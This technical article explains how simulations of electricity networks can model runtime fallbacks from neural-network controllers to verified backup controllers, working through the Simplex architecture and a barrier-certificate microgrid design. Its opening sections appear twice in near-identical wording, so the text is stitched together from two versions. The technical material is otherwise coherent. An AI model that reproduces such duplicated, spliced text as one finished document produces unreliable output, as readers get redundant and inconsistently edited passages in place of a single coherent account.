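# Modeling runtime fallbacks from learned controllers to verified backups in infrastructure simulations

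## What a runtime fallback is and what a simulation has to represent

A runtime fallback lets engineers run a physical system with a controller that nobody has proved safe. A monitor checks the system as it runs, and a simpler controller takes over when the monitor detects trouble. They have used this approach in aircraft, model race cars, semiconductor equipment and power systems. Machine learning has made the idea more attractive, because a trained neural network can outperform a conventional controller but be too large and opaque for a complete safety proof.

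In a small electricity network, or microgrid, for example, an inverter turns direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid needs, and a controller has to set the inverter's voltage hundreds of times a second. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network for this, trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the neural network according to numerical rewards. The backup is a droop controller, a simple proportional rule that power engineers have long used to regulate voltage. A third component reads the inverter's state and the neural network's proposed output, and selects which controller acts.

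The *learned controller* is a trained control policy, usually a neural network, whose behavior nobody has proved safe. The *backup controller* is the simpler one that takes over. At each step, the *decision module* selects which controller acts on the *plant*, the physical system under control. A switch from the learned controller to the backup is a *failover*. The term also covers a switch from a normal supply or service to its substitute, as when a hospital's generator starts after the mains fail. Much of the literature calls the learned controller "advanced", "primary" or "complex", and the backup "baseline" or "safety".

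### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The standard design for such a fallback, the Simplex architecture, is older than its use with neural networks. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, when some manufacturers were afraid to improve their own software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) includes an anecdote about a research department that demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had halted production and the technician who wrote the code had left the company.

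The usual protection was to run copies of one program on several computers and have them vote on the output. This did not help, because the copies share the same design errors. Voting also leads to what Sha and his co-authors called the upgrade paradox: if engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version takes the system down. Sha and his co-authors proposed "analytic redundancy" instead, in which two components may produce different outputs as long as both meet the same stated requirements. An airliner's oxygen masks are redundant to its pressurized cabin in this sense, because they also keep passengers alive, although they are a worse way to breathe.

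Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapor deposition process used in chip manufacturing, aiming to introduce new control software while the process ran. Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* then generalized the idea. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarizes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Development teams had often hoped to achieve reliability by writing several versions of a program independently. According to Foo's slide summary of the 2001 paper, Sha showed that splitting resources among versions can raise or lower reliability, and that the important thing is a simple, reliable core for the critical functions.

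*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs first, with a time limit and through an interface that lets it rearrange items but not add or delete them. A quick check then tests whether its output is in order. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

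Physical control is harder because often nobody can check whether a command is correct before it takes effect. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to. The system rejects any command that might take the plant outside the stability margin and accepts the rest, whether or not they are correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new controller for normal flight and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary one can stabilize.

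The backup in that example had more than 25 years of service behind it. Long service is good evidence of safety but not a proof, and "verified" here means only that someone has proved the backup safe under stated assumptions. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule, and argues that the promised guarantees are lost without the verification step. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes designs that avoid a full proof by simulating the backup's next maneuver while the system runs and always keeping the last maneuver that passed the check. Designers then have to prove that the check is correct and that the state in which the maneuver ends is safe.

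Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still propose Simplex as a runtime layer, extending it beyond its original purpose to vehicles and robots that incorporate large general-purpose networks.

### Three designs with different triggers

Simplex switching replaces the controller in response to a predicted unsafe state. It depends on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the plant safe. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall. A car with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v, so at distance d it is recoverable only if v² ≤ 2ad. With eight meters left and maximum braking of one meter per second squared, the limit is four meters per second. At five meters per second, the car will hit the wall even under maximum braking. Similarly,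 a voltage can be inside its permitted band but changing too fast for the backup to keep it there.

In the switching rule given by Damare and colleagues, the decision module switches to the backup if the proposed action could make the plant unsafe during the next control period or could leave it outside the recoverable region when that period ends. If the plant starts in a recoverable state, safety follows by induction, because in each period either the learned controller's action keeps the plant safe and recoverable or the backup takes over from a state it can handle. The proof does not depend on any property of the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating it.

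The backup's safety proof does depend on properties of the rest of the system. Sha lists three: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component or the switching software, the simple component must run on time, and it must work under all the faults the designers assumed. The plant model must also be right, because a broken line or a failed sensor can change the dynamics on which the proof is based.

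A safe switching rule is easy to write if performance does not matter, because the decision module could use the backup all the time, as Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) note in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. The difficulty is keeping the learned controller in use for as long as possible. For their model race car, they compute all the positions the car could reach over a short horizon under the current command, and the decision module switches to the backup if any of these overlaps an obstacle.

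A *shield* works on a smaller scale. It is a runtime check that blocks or replaces single proposed actions and leaves the learned controller in charge. The trigger is an unsafe action, and the next action from the network goes through if it passes the check. Safety filters are the continuous relative of shields. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every step:

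minimize ‖u − u_des‖² over the permitted inputs u, subject to constraints that keep the state in the safe set,

where u_des is the input that the learned controller proposed. The plant receives the nearest safe input, which is often only slightly different from the proposed one. The intervention is therefore smoother than a switch, at the price of more computation. The border with Simplex is less sharp than the names suggest. A Simplex system that substitutes the backup's action for one step and reconsiders at the next is hard to tell from a shield.

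An *out-of-distribution detector* flags inputs unlike those the learned controller was trained on, and a designer can use that flag to trigger a failover. Zheng and colleagues recommend something similar, that a learned component should output "unknown" when its uncertainty exceeds a set bound or its operating assumptions fail. Such a detector can trigger a failover when no unsafe state is approaching, since a network may handle an unfamiliar input well. It can also fail to trigger one when the network makes a bad decision on a familiar input.

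Any of these triggers can err, so a simulation needs two error rates. The *miss rate* is the probability that the detector does not trigger a failover when the learned controller is about to act unsafely. The *false alarm rate* is the probability that it triggers one when the controller would have acted safely.

### The arrangement as a hybrid system

A plant with two controllers and a switch is what mathematicians call a hybrid system: some of its variables change continuously and at least one changes in jumps. Let x be the state of the plant, for instance its voltages and currents, and let the mode q be either "learned" or "backup". Then

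x′ = f(x, u_q),

where x′ is the rate of change of x, u_q is the input from whichever controller is in charge, and f describes the physics. The rule for q completes the model. In the form that Damare and colleagues use:

- If q is "learned" and the failover condition holds for the current state and the proposed action, q becomes "backup".
- If q is "backup" and the return condition holds for the current state, q becomes "learned".
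- In all other cases q stays as it is.

The last line gives the system a memory, but Hobbs and colleagues also present a version without one. Let h(x) measure how far the state x lies inside the safe set, with h = 0 on the boundary. The backup acts whenever h(x) ≤ ε, for some small buffer ε, and the learned controller acts otherwise. (Their printed inequality points the other way, which contradicts their explanation that the backup acts near the boundary.) Under this rule, a plant can hover at the threshold and switch rapidly between controllers. They call this chatter, and the harms they mention include worn actuators and interrupted components.

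The remedy is a stricter *return rule*, the condition under which control goes back to the learned controller or the normal supply. Damare and colleagues allow a return only when the failover condition is likely to stay false for several control periods. *Latching* is stricter still and keeps the unit on the backup until a person or a separate rule resets it. The ground-collision system on F-16 fighters takes control from the pilot when a crash is imminent. It holds its pull-up maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other systems require a supervised restart.

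Maderbacher and colleagues use the general formalism, the hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, a law of motion for each mode, and a set of jumps between modes. Each jump has a guard, which is the condition for taking it, and may have a reset, which assigns new values to some variables at that instant. The reset is easy to overlook. When another controller takes over, the controllers' stored values and outputs can change abruptly, even though the takeover does not itself make a physical quantity such as voltage do so. These abrupt changes cause a *switching transient*, a temporary disturbance in the plant.

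This form also fits controllers without a neural network. A conventional transfer switch, which moves a building from the grid to its generator, has a state, a mode, a failover condition and a return rule. Incidents with such switches are therefore evidence of how failovers behave when many happen together, but not of how often a learned controller goes wrong.

A simulation of many units needs a copy of the model for each, with these entries:

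- The current mode, and how long the unit has been in it.
- The trigger, with its threshold and the measurement it uses.
- The detection delay, from the moment the condition becomes true until the backup acts. In the car example a delay of half a second at constant speed lowers the safe limit from 4 to about 3.5 meters per second.
- The behavior of the backup, including the power it draws or supplies and how long it can last. "Safe" is too little information for the neighboring units.
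- The return rule, with any waiting time.
- Whether the unit latches, and if a person has to reset it, how long that takes.
- What the unit shares with others: a software version, a threshold setting, a sensor, a communication link, a repair crew.

The last entry, which most single-unit studies don't need, makes possible a *common-cause failover*, in which one event or shared design feature causes many units to fail over together. Return rules also matter more in a group. Damare and colleagues could design theirs by rule of thumb because it does not affect the safety of their inverter. But a thousand units returning to the grid in the same second create a new disturbance, regardless of what has been proved about each unit on its own.

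### How much of the fallback to simulate

A modeler can leave out the learned controller and simulate only what the backup guarantees. The induction argument justifies this because if safety holds for every possible learned controller, it doesn't depend on the details of a particular one. The simulation then allows the unit to do anything within its recoverable region. This approach takes little compute and remains valid when the controller is retrained. It assumes that the proof fits the real plant, that the fallback never triggers late, and that the surroundings stay within the proof's limits. I would be wary of that last assumption in a cascading failure.

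## What a runtime fallback is and what a simulation has to represent

A runtime fallback lets a physical system run with a controller that nobody has proved safe. A monitor checks the system while it operates and switches to a simpler controller when it detects trouble. Engineers have applied this to aircraft, model race cars, semiconductor equipment and power systems. Machine learning has made the idea more attractive, because a trained neural network can outperform a conventional controller but still be too large and opaque for a complete safety proof.

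In a solar-powered microgrid (a small electricity network), for example, the panels produce direct current, an inverter converts it to the alternating current the microgrid needs, and a controller must set the inverter's voltage hundreds of times a second. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the network according to numerical rewards, as this controller. The backup is a droop controller, a simple proportional rule that power engineers have long used to regulate voltage. A third component reads the inverter's state and the neural network's proposed output, then selects which controller acts.

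The *learned controller* is a control policy obtained by training, usually a neural network, whose behavior nobody has proved safe. The *backup controller* is a simpler controller that takes over from it. At each step, the *decision module* selects which of the two acts on the *plant*, the physical system under control. A switch from the learned controller to the backup is a *failover*. The term also applies to a switch from a normal supply or service to its substitute, as when a hospital's generator starts after the mains fail. Much of the literature calls the learned controller "advanced", "primary" or "complex", and the backup "baseline" or "safety".

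### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The standard design for such a fallback is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, before it was used with neural networks, to address the risk of changing industrial control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that were afraid to improve their own software. In one anecdote, a research department demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant, but the line manager kept it out of the factory because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought production down and the technician who wrote the code had left the company.

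The usual protection, in which several computers run copies of one program and vote on the output, did not help because the copies share design errors. Voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes the upgraded ones, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the upgrade can take the system down. Sha and colleagues instead proposed "analytic redundancy", in which two components may produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the same stated requirements. An airliner's oxygen masks provide this kind of backup for its pressurized cabin, since they are a worse way to breathe but still keep the passengers alive.

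*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapor deposition process used in chip manufacturing, to introduce new control software while the process ran. Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* then generalized the idea. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, summarizes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha also challenged the hope that building several different versions of a program is enough to make a system reliable. According to a slide summary by Foo, Sha showed that splitting resources among versions can raise or lower reliability, and that the important thing is a simple and reliable core for the critical functions.

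*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explained the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs first, under a time limit and through an interface that lets it rearrange items but not add or delete any. A quick check then tests whether its output is in order. If the output is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

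Physical control is harder, because often nobody can check whether a command is correct before it takes effect. Sha's approach instead checks the state the command would lead to. The system rejects any command that might make the plant unstable and lets the rest through, even bad ones. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary one can stabilize.

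The backup in that example had more than 25 years of service behind it, which is good evidence but not a proof. Here, "verified" means only that someone has proved the backup safe under stated assumptions. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule, and argues that the promised guarantees do not hold without the verification step. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes designs that avoid a full proof of the backup by simulating its next maneuver while the system runs and always keeping the last maneuver that passed the check. The proof then has to cover the check and the safe state in which the maneuver ends.

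The Simplex architecture is still relevant beyond its original purpose. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that incorporate foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots.

### Three designs with different triggers

Simplex switching reacts to a predicted unsafe state by replacing the controller. It depends on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the plant safe. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car heading for a wall. A car with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v, so at distance d it is recoverable only if v² ≤ 2ad. With eight meters left and maximum braking of one meter per second squared, the limit is four meters per second. At five meters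 per second, the car will hit the wall even under full braking. Similarly, a voltage can be inside its permitted band but moving too fast for the backup to keep it there.

In Damare and colleagues' rule, the decision module switches to the backup if the learned controller's proposed action could make the plant unsafe during the next control period or leave it outside the recoverable region at the end of that period. If the plant starts in a recoverable state, safety follows by induction, because in each period either the learned controller's action keeps the plant safe and recoverable or the backup takes over from a state it can handle. The proof uses no property of the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating it.

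The proof does depend on the rest of the system. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the switching software, and that the simple component runs on time and works under all the faults the designers assumed. The plant model must also be right, because a broken line or a failed actuator can change the dynamics that the proof assumes.

The difficulty in writing a safe switching rule is leaving the learned controller in charge for as long as possible. If performance did not matter, the decision module could use the backup all the time, as Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) note in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. For their model race car, they compute all the positions the car could reach over a short horizon under the current command, and switch to the backup if any of these overlaps an obstacle.

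A *shield* works on a smaller scale. It is a runtime check that blocks or replaces single proposed actions and leaves the learned controller in charge. The trigger is an unsafe action, and the next action from the network goes through if it passes the check. Safety filters are the continuous relative of shields. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every step:

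minimize ‖u − u_des‖² over the permitted inputs u, subject to constraints that keep the state in the safe set,

where u_des is the input that the learned controller proposed. The plant receives the nearest input that meets the constraints. The intervention is therefore smoother than a switch, at the price of more computation. The border with Simplex is less sharp than the names suggest. A Simplex system that substitutes the backup's action for one step and reconsiders at the next is hard to tell from a shield.

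An *out-of-distribution detector* flags inputs unlike those in the learned controller's training data, and a designer can connect that flag to a failover. Zheng and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that a learned component should output "unknown" when its uncertainty exceeds a set bound or its operating assumptions fail. Such a detector can trigger a failover even when no unsafe state is approaching, since the network may handle an unfamiliar input well. It can also miss a bad decision that the network makes on a familiar input.

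Any of these triggers can err, so a simulation needs two error rates. The *miss rate* is the probability that the detector fails to trigger a failover when the learned controller is about to act unsafely. The *false alarm rate* is the probability that it triggers a failover when the controller would have acted safely.

### The arrangement as a hybrid system

A plant with two controllers and a switch is what mathematicians call a hybrid system: some of its variables change continuously and at least one changes in jumps. Let x be the state of the plant, for instance its voltages and currents, and let the mode q be either "learned" or "backup". Then

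x′ = f(x, u_q),

where x′ is the rate of change of x, u_q is the input from whichever controller is in charge, and f describes the physics. The rule for q completes the model. In the form that Damare and colleagues use:

- If q is "learned" and the failover condition holds for the current state and the proposed action, q becomes "backup".
- If q is "backup" and the return condition holds for the current state, q becomes "learned".
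- In all other cases q stays as it is.

The last line gives the system a memory, but Hobbs and colleagues also present a version without one. Let h(x) measure how far the state x lies inside the safe set, with h = 0 on the boundary. The backup acts whenever h(x) ≤ ε, for some small buffer ε, and the learned controller acts otherwise. (Their printed inequality points the other way, which contradicts their explanation that the backup acts near the boundary.) Under this rule, a plant can hover at the threshold and switch rapidly between controllers. They call this chatter and say its harmful effects include worn actuators and interrupted components.

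The remedy is a stricter *return rule*, the condition under which control goes back to the learned controller or the normal supply. Damare and colleagues allow a return only when the failover condition is likely to stay false for several control periods. A stricter option, *latching*, keeps the unit on the backup until a person or a separate rule resets it. The ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, which takes over from the pilot when a crash is imminent, holds its pull-up maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other systems require a supervised restart.

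Maderbacher and colleagues use the general formalism, the hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, a law of motion for each mode, and a set of jumps between modes. Each jump has a guard, which is the condition for taking it, and may have a reset, which assigns new values to some variables at that instant. The reset is easy to overlook, but the controllers' stored values and outputs can change suddenly when another controller takes over, even though the switch alone does not cause a sudden change in voltage. The result is a *switching transient*, a temporary disturbance in the plant caused by the change of controller.

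This form doesn't require a neural network, since a conventional transfer switch that moves a building from the grid to its generator also has a mode, a failover condition and a return rule. Incidents with such switches are therefore evidence about how failovers behave in large numbers, but not about how often a learned controller fails.

A simulation of many units needs a copy of the model for each, with these entries:

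- The current mode, and how long the unit has been in it.
- The trigger, with its threshold and the measurement it uses.
- The detection delay, from the moment the condition becomes true until the backup acts. In the car example a delay of half a second at constant speed lowers the safe limit from 4 to about 3.5 meters per second.
- The behavior of the backup, including the power it draws or supplies and how long it can last. "Safe" is too little information for predicting what happens to the neighboring units.
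- The return rule, with any waiting time.
- Whether the unit latches, and if a person has to reset it, how long that takes.
- What the unit shares with others: a software version, a threshold setting, a sensor, a communication link, a repair crew.

A study of a single unit does not need the last entry. In a group, it makes possible a *common-cause failover*, in which one event or shared design feature causes many units to fail over together. Return rules also matter more in a group. Damare and colleagues could design their return rule by rule of thumb because it does not affect the safety of their inverter. But if a thousand units return to the grid in the same second, they create a new disturbance, even if each unit's own proof is sound.

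### How much of the fallback to simulate

A modeler can leave out the learned controller and simulate only what the backup guarantees. The induction argument justifies this because, if safety holds for every possible learned controller, it doesn't depend on the details of any particular one. The simulation then lets the unit do anything within its recoverable region. This approach takes little computation and remains valid after retraining. It assumes that the proof fits the real plant, that the trigger never comes late, and that the surroundings stay within the limits the proof allows. The last assumption is the most worrying because a cascade changes the unit's surroundings.

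A simulation that includes both controllers and the switch between them produces the misses, false alarms and transients that the modeler would otherwise have to assume. It requires the trained network or a good imitation of it, and a time step short enough for the control loop. Damare and colleagues used steps of 3.2 milliseconds, at which one simulated hour takes 1,125,000 steps per unit. That much computation is manageable for one inverter but heavy for a region with thousands. The results also hold only for the conditions simulated, and a learned controller may fail in others.

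The coarsest option replaces the whole arrangement with a failure probability per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the learned controller is about to act unsafely. Write m for the miss rate and b for the probability that the backup fails even when the decision module calls it in time. The probability of losing the unit on one demand is

p = m + (1 − m)b.

If, for example, the detector has a miss rate of 5 percent and the backup fails once in a thousand calls, p is about 5.1 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the detector, so a better backup would hardly change it. Each false alarm also moves a unit to its backup, but false alarms do not affect p.

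Reliability engineers usually want a probability over time. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, course slides based on Sha's own, gives the common formula R(t) = e^(−λt), where R(t) is the chance of no failure up to time t and λ is a constant failure rate. If demands arrive at random at an average rate r, then λ = rp. With two demands a year and the value of p above, the unit has about a 36 percent chance of going ten years without a loss.

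This option stores only p, so it does not record whether failures are independent. Suppose ten units each face a demand, and p is 5 percent. The expected number of losses is 0.5 either way. But the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten trillion if the failures are independent, and one in twenty if all ten units share the flaw that causes the failure.

The difference matters for infrastructure because losses spread. In a *cascade*, the loss of one unit puts extra load or some other disturbance on the rest, more units drop out, and the process repeats. *Cascade size* is the number of units, or the amount of load, lost because of one initial disturbance. A modeler has to decide what counts as lost. When a data center switches to its own generators, its servers keep running, so its owner has lost nothing, but the grid operator has lost a large load.

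A fallback can limit the size of a cascade by keeping a failing unit in service, so that its loss doesn't trigger further failures. But a fallback can also disconnect a unit from the grid, or switch hundreds of units to their backup controllers at the same moment, and the remaining units then have to absorb a new disturbance.

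## A neural voltage controller in a microgrid with a droop controller behind it

Modelers need to know how one fallback behaves before they can simulate hundreds. Damare and colleagues' solar inverter is simple enough to work through in full. The derivation and the main tests date from 2022. A November 2024 revision broadened the method, and a journal published it in 2025.

### The plant and its two controllers

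The microgrid has a load and three sources: solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. It can run connected to the main grid, where the sources only inject power, or as an island, where they have to hold the voltage and frequency themselves. Damare and colleagues tested three configurations: the panels alone with the main grid, the panels and the diesel generator as an island, and all three sources as an island with the battery discharging. They left out a charging battery because it is equivalent to another load.

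The fallback covers only the voltage of the solar inverter. Power engineers convert the three alternating voltages of a grid into two numbers, d and q, which are constant when the grid is steady. The inverter's d voltage has to stay within 3 percent of 0.48 kilovolts, that is, between 465.6 and 494.4 volts.

The backup is the droop controller. In the one-line form that Damare and colleagues give for voltage, it makes the inverter behave as

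v′ = v* − v + k(Q* − Q),

where v is the voltage and v* its reference value, Q is the reactive power that the inverter delivers and Q* the amount planned for it, and k is a fixed coefficient. Reactive power is the part of the flow that swings back and forth between source and load without doing work. If the inverter delivers more of it than planned, the rule lets the voltage settle a little below the reference, in proportion to the excess. A similar rule ties frequency to ordinary power.

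The learned controller is a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons. It has the same inputs and outputs as the droop controller, so either can drive the inverter. Damare and colleagues trained it for about two hours on a million simulated one-step transitions. An action earned 100 points if it left the voltage in a narrow band around the reference and lost 1,000 if it would have triggered a failover. Otherwise, the penalty grew with the square of the voltage error.

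The network performed better than the droop controller. With the panels alone, it brought the voltage into the narrow band in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller, and it was about 30 percent faster in the other two configurations. Once in the band, the voltage deviated from the reference about a quarter as much as it did under the droop controller.

### A certificate for the droop controller

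The decision module needs to know which states the droop controller can still rescue. Computing that region exactly is usually too hard, so Damare and colleagues use a *barrier certificate*, a function h of the state that proves a whole region safe at once. They state three conditions:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 for every state x outside the unsafe set.
2. h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
3. ḣ(x) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every state, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0.

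The third condition must hold while the droop controller is running the plant. It allows h to fall where h is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. A plant that starts with h above zero therefore never reaches a state where h is negative, and by the second condition h is negative in every unsafe state. So every state with h(x) > 0 belongs to the recoverable region.

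This argument doesn't use the first condition, which is too strong if taken literally because it would require every safe state to be recoverable. The certificates that Damare and colleagues construct cover only a region inside the voltage limits. The construction starts with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as the droop controller brings the plant to rest. The largest set of the form "energy below c" that fits inside the limits is already a certified region, though a small one. An optimization program then enlarges it in steps and checks each step by writing certain polynomials as sums of squares, which cannot be negative.

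The method requires polynomial dynamics, and converting to d and q makes the droop controller's equations polynomial without approximation. The certificates for the three configurations are polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms.

A certificate can also be a neural network. Damare and colleagues implemented a method that trains a network to serve as h, uses an optimization solver to search for states that violate the conditions, and trains the network further on any it finds. They used the polynomials for the microgrid experiments. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes verifying neural certificates while the controller runs.

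### From the certificate to a switching rule

The certificate proves that the droop controller is safe wherever h is positive. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module only has to check whether h will still be positive after the network's proposed action u is applied to the plant for one control period.

An earlier barrier-based design answered this by computing, in every period, all the states the plant could reach. Damare and colleagues replaced that calculation with a Taylor expansion, which predicts a quantity from its current value and its current derivatives. With η for the length of the control period, the prediction is

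ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + ḣη + ḧη²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

The derivatives depend on the action u because it determines how the state changes. An engineer can derive all the formulas in advance from the plant equations using the chain rule, so the decision module only has to evaluate a polynomial during operation.

Cutting the series off after n terms leaves an error. Taylor's theorem bounds it by the size of the first omitted term, at its worst:

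λ(u) = the maximum of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(x, u)| ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! over all admissible states x.

The admissible states form a box. Each variable has lower and upper bounds, which reflect physical limits and simple safety requirements. Without the box, the maximum could be infinite. But λ(u) is a valid bound only if the plant stays inside the box for the whole period.

Under the second half of the rule, the engineer finds the fastest rise and fastest fall possible for each variable anywhere in the box under action u, multiplies both by η, and moves the walls of the box inwards by those amounts. A plant that starts the period inside the shrunken box cannot leave the full box before the period ends.

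The decision module switches to the droop controller if either of these holds:

- ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or
- x lies outside the shrunken box.

If neither holds, the plant stays in the full box for the whole period, so the error bound is valid. The true value of h at the end of the period is then at least ĥ(x, u) − λ(u), which is above zero. The plant therefore ends the period in a recoverable state, as the induction argument requires.

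The published proof by Damare and colleagues has a small gap. It treats ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) as a lower bound on h throughout the 3.2-millisecond period, but the expression bounds h only at the end. In principle, h could dip below zero and recover within the period. A modeler who wants the full guarantee can test the lowest predicted value over the period instead of the last one, since the same λ(u) is a valid margin throughout the period.

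### An example with invented numbers

Let v be a voltage's deviation from its reference, with a safe range of ±15 volts. The plant and these numbers are invented for illustration. Take h(v) = 225 − v², which is positive inside the limits and negative outside. The backup moves v about a tenth of the way to zero each period. This raises h whenever the backup acts, so the third condition holds.

Now a faulty learned controller pushes the voltage up by 2 volts per period. With time measured in periods, the first derivative of h is −2v × 2 = −4v. The second derivative is −8, so a prediction that stops after the first derivative has an error of at most 8/2 = 4.

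| Deviation v | h(v) | Predicted h | Prediction minus error bound | Controller for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 V | 125 | 85 | 81 | learned |
| 12 V | 81 | 33 | 29 | learned |
| 14 V | 29 | −27 | −31 | backup |

At 14 volts the plant is still safe and h is still positive, but one more period under the learned controller would take it to 16 volts, so the switch comes at the last possible moment. The bound is this tight only because h is quadratic and the push is constant. In a real plant, λ(u) is the worst case over the whole box, so the switch usually comes somewhat earlier than necessary.

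If the box is ±20 volts, the upper limit tightens to 18 volts under this action, and 14 volts is well inside it. The second test would matter for a variable near the edge of its permitted range while h was still well above zero.

### The way back

Control returns to the network when

h(x) ≥ mη|ḣ(x)|

and the state also lies inside a box whose walls have moved in by m periods of the fastest possible movement. The designer chooses m, a number larger than 1. The first part means that h, if it kept changing at its present rate, would take at least m periods to reach zero.

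Damare and colleagues call the rule heuristic because the rate is not guaranteed to persist. Using the fastest possible change of h instead would have guaranteed m periods without another failover, but they decided against it because the droop controller might then stay in control longer than desired.

The return rule measures how fast h changes under the backup, which is a poor guide to what the learned controller will do next. In the invented example with m = 3, the backup takes v from 14 to 12.6 volts, where h is 66 and three periods of change amount to 95, so the backup stays in charge. At 11.3 volts, h is 96 and three periods of change amount to 77, so the learned controller returns. If it still has the same fault, it pushes the voltage to 13.3, and the next test triggers a second failover after a single period. Each handover can also make the inverter's output jump. A minimum time on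 the backup, or dwell time, would slow the cycle.

The return rule can affect safety in the decision logic that Damare and colleagues print, although they also hold that it does not. When the droop controller is in charge and the return rule is true, the network takes over at once, and the module does not run the forward test on its first action. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which describes the framework on which the microgrid design builds, requires that a state that satisfies the return rule never satisfy the failover condition, whatever the action. The microgrid's heuristic return rule makes a violation of this requirement unlikely but does not rule it out. A simple fix is to return control only if the network's proposed action also passes the forward test. With that check, the return rule affects only performance, so simulations that copy the logic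 should include the check too.

### The tests on the real-time simulator

Damare and colleagues ran their experiments on RTDS, a simulator that power companies and researchers use because it runs in real time, which lets outside equipment connect to it as if to a real grid. Each run lasted ten seconds. The control period and the simulator's time step were both 3.2 milliseconds, the largest step the simulator allowed in this setup.

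Damare and colleagues tested the switching rule on the panels alone, connected to the grid, using a fourth-order Taylor prediction. They replaced the neural network with a dummy controller whose constant outputs drove the voltage steadily upwards. This was sensible, since the trained network hardly ever triggers a failover, but the result describes the rule's timing under only one simple fault. Over 100 runs with starting voltages within 1 percent of the reference, the decision module switched at a mean of 0.4921 kilovolts, below the limit of 0.4944. It switched after 127.4 steps on average, and without the switch the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2.

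The difference is 2.8 steps, or about 9 milliseconds. Damare and colleagues take this as evidence that the rule is not overly conservative, which seems fair. The means also show why a prediction from derivatives is better than a plain voltage threshold. The voltage rose by roughly 12 volts in the first 127 steps and by 2.3 volts in the last three. At the average rate before the switch, the violation would have come 24 steps later.

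The neural network ran on a PC off campus, because RTDS limits the size of the networks it can host. A round trip between the simulator and the PC took 4.34 milliseconds, most of it spent in the communication network. This is longer than a control period, so each of the neural network's actions arrived one period late. The delay did not weaken the guarantee, because the decision module and the droop controller ran inside the simulator, and the module tests whatever action it has received against the current state. A similar delay in the measurements reaching the decision module would be much more serious, because it would use up about half of the 9 milliseconds.

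In 100 ordinary runs per configuration, the network never triggered a failover. To provoke failovers, Damare and colleagues used an attack algorithm that makes small changes to the network's input in the direction that most worsens its action. From 100,000 starting states, it found 8, 6 and 5 successful attacks in the three configurations. All of them led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the fallback in place. The highest success rate, 0.008 percent, measures how often this attack works, so it cannot be used as the network's error rate in normal service. The experiments show only that such errors are rare.

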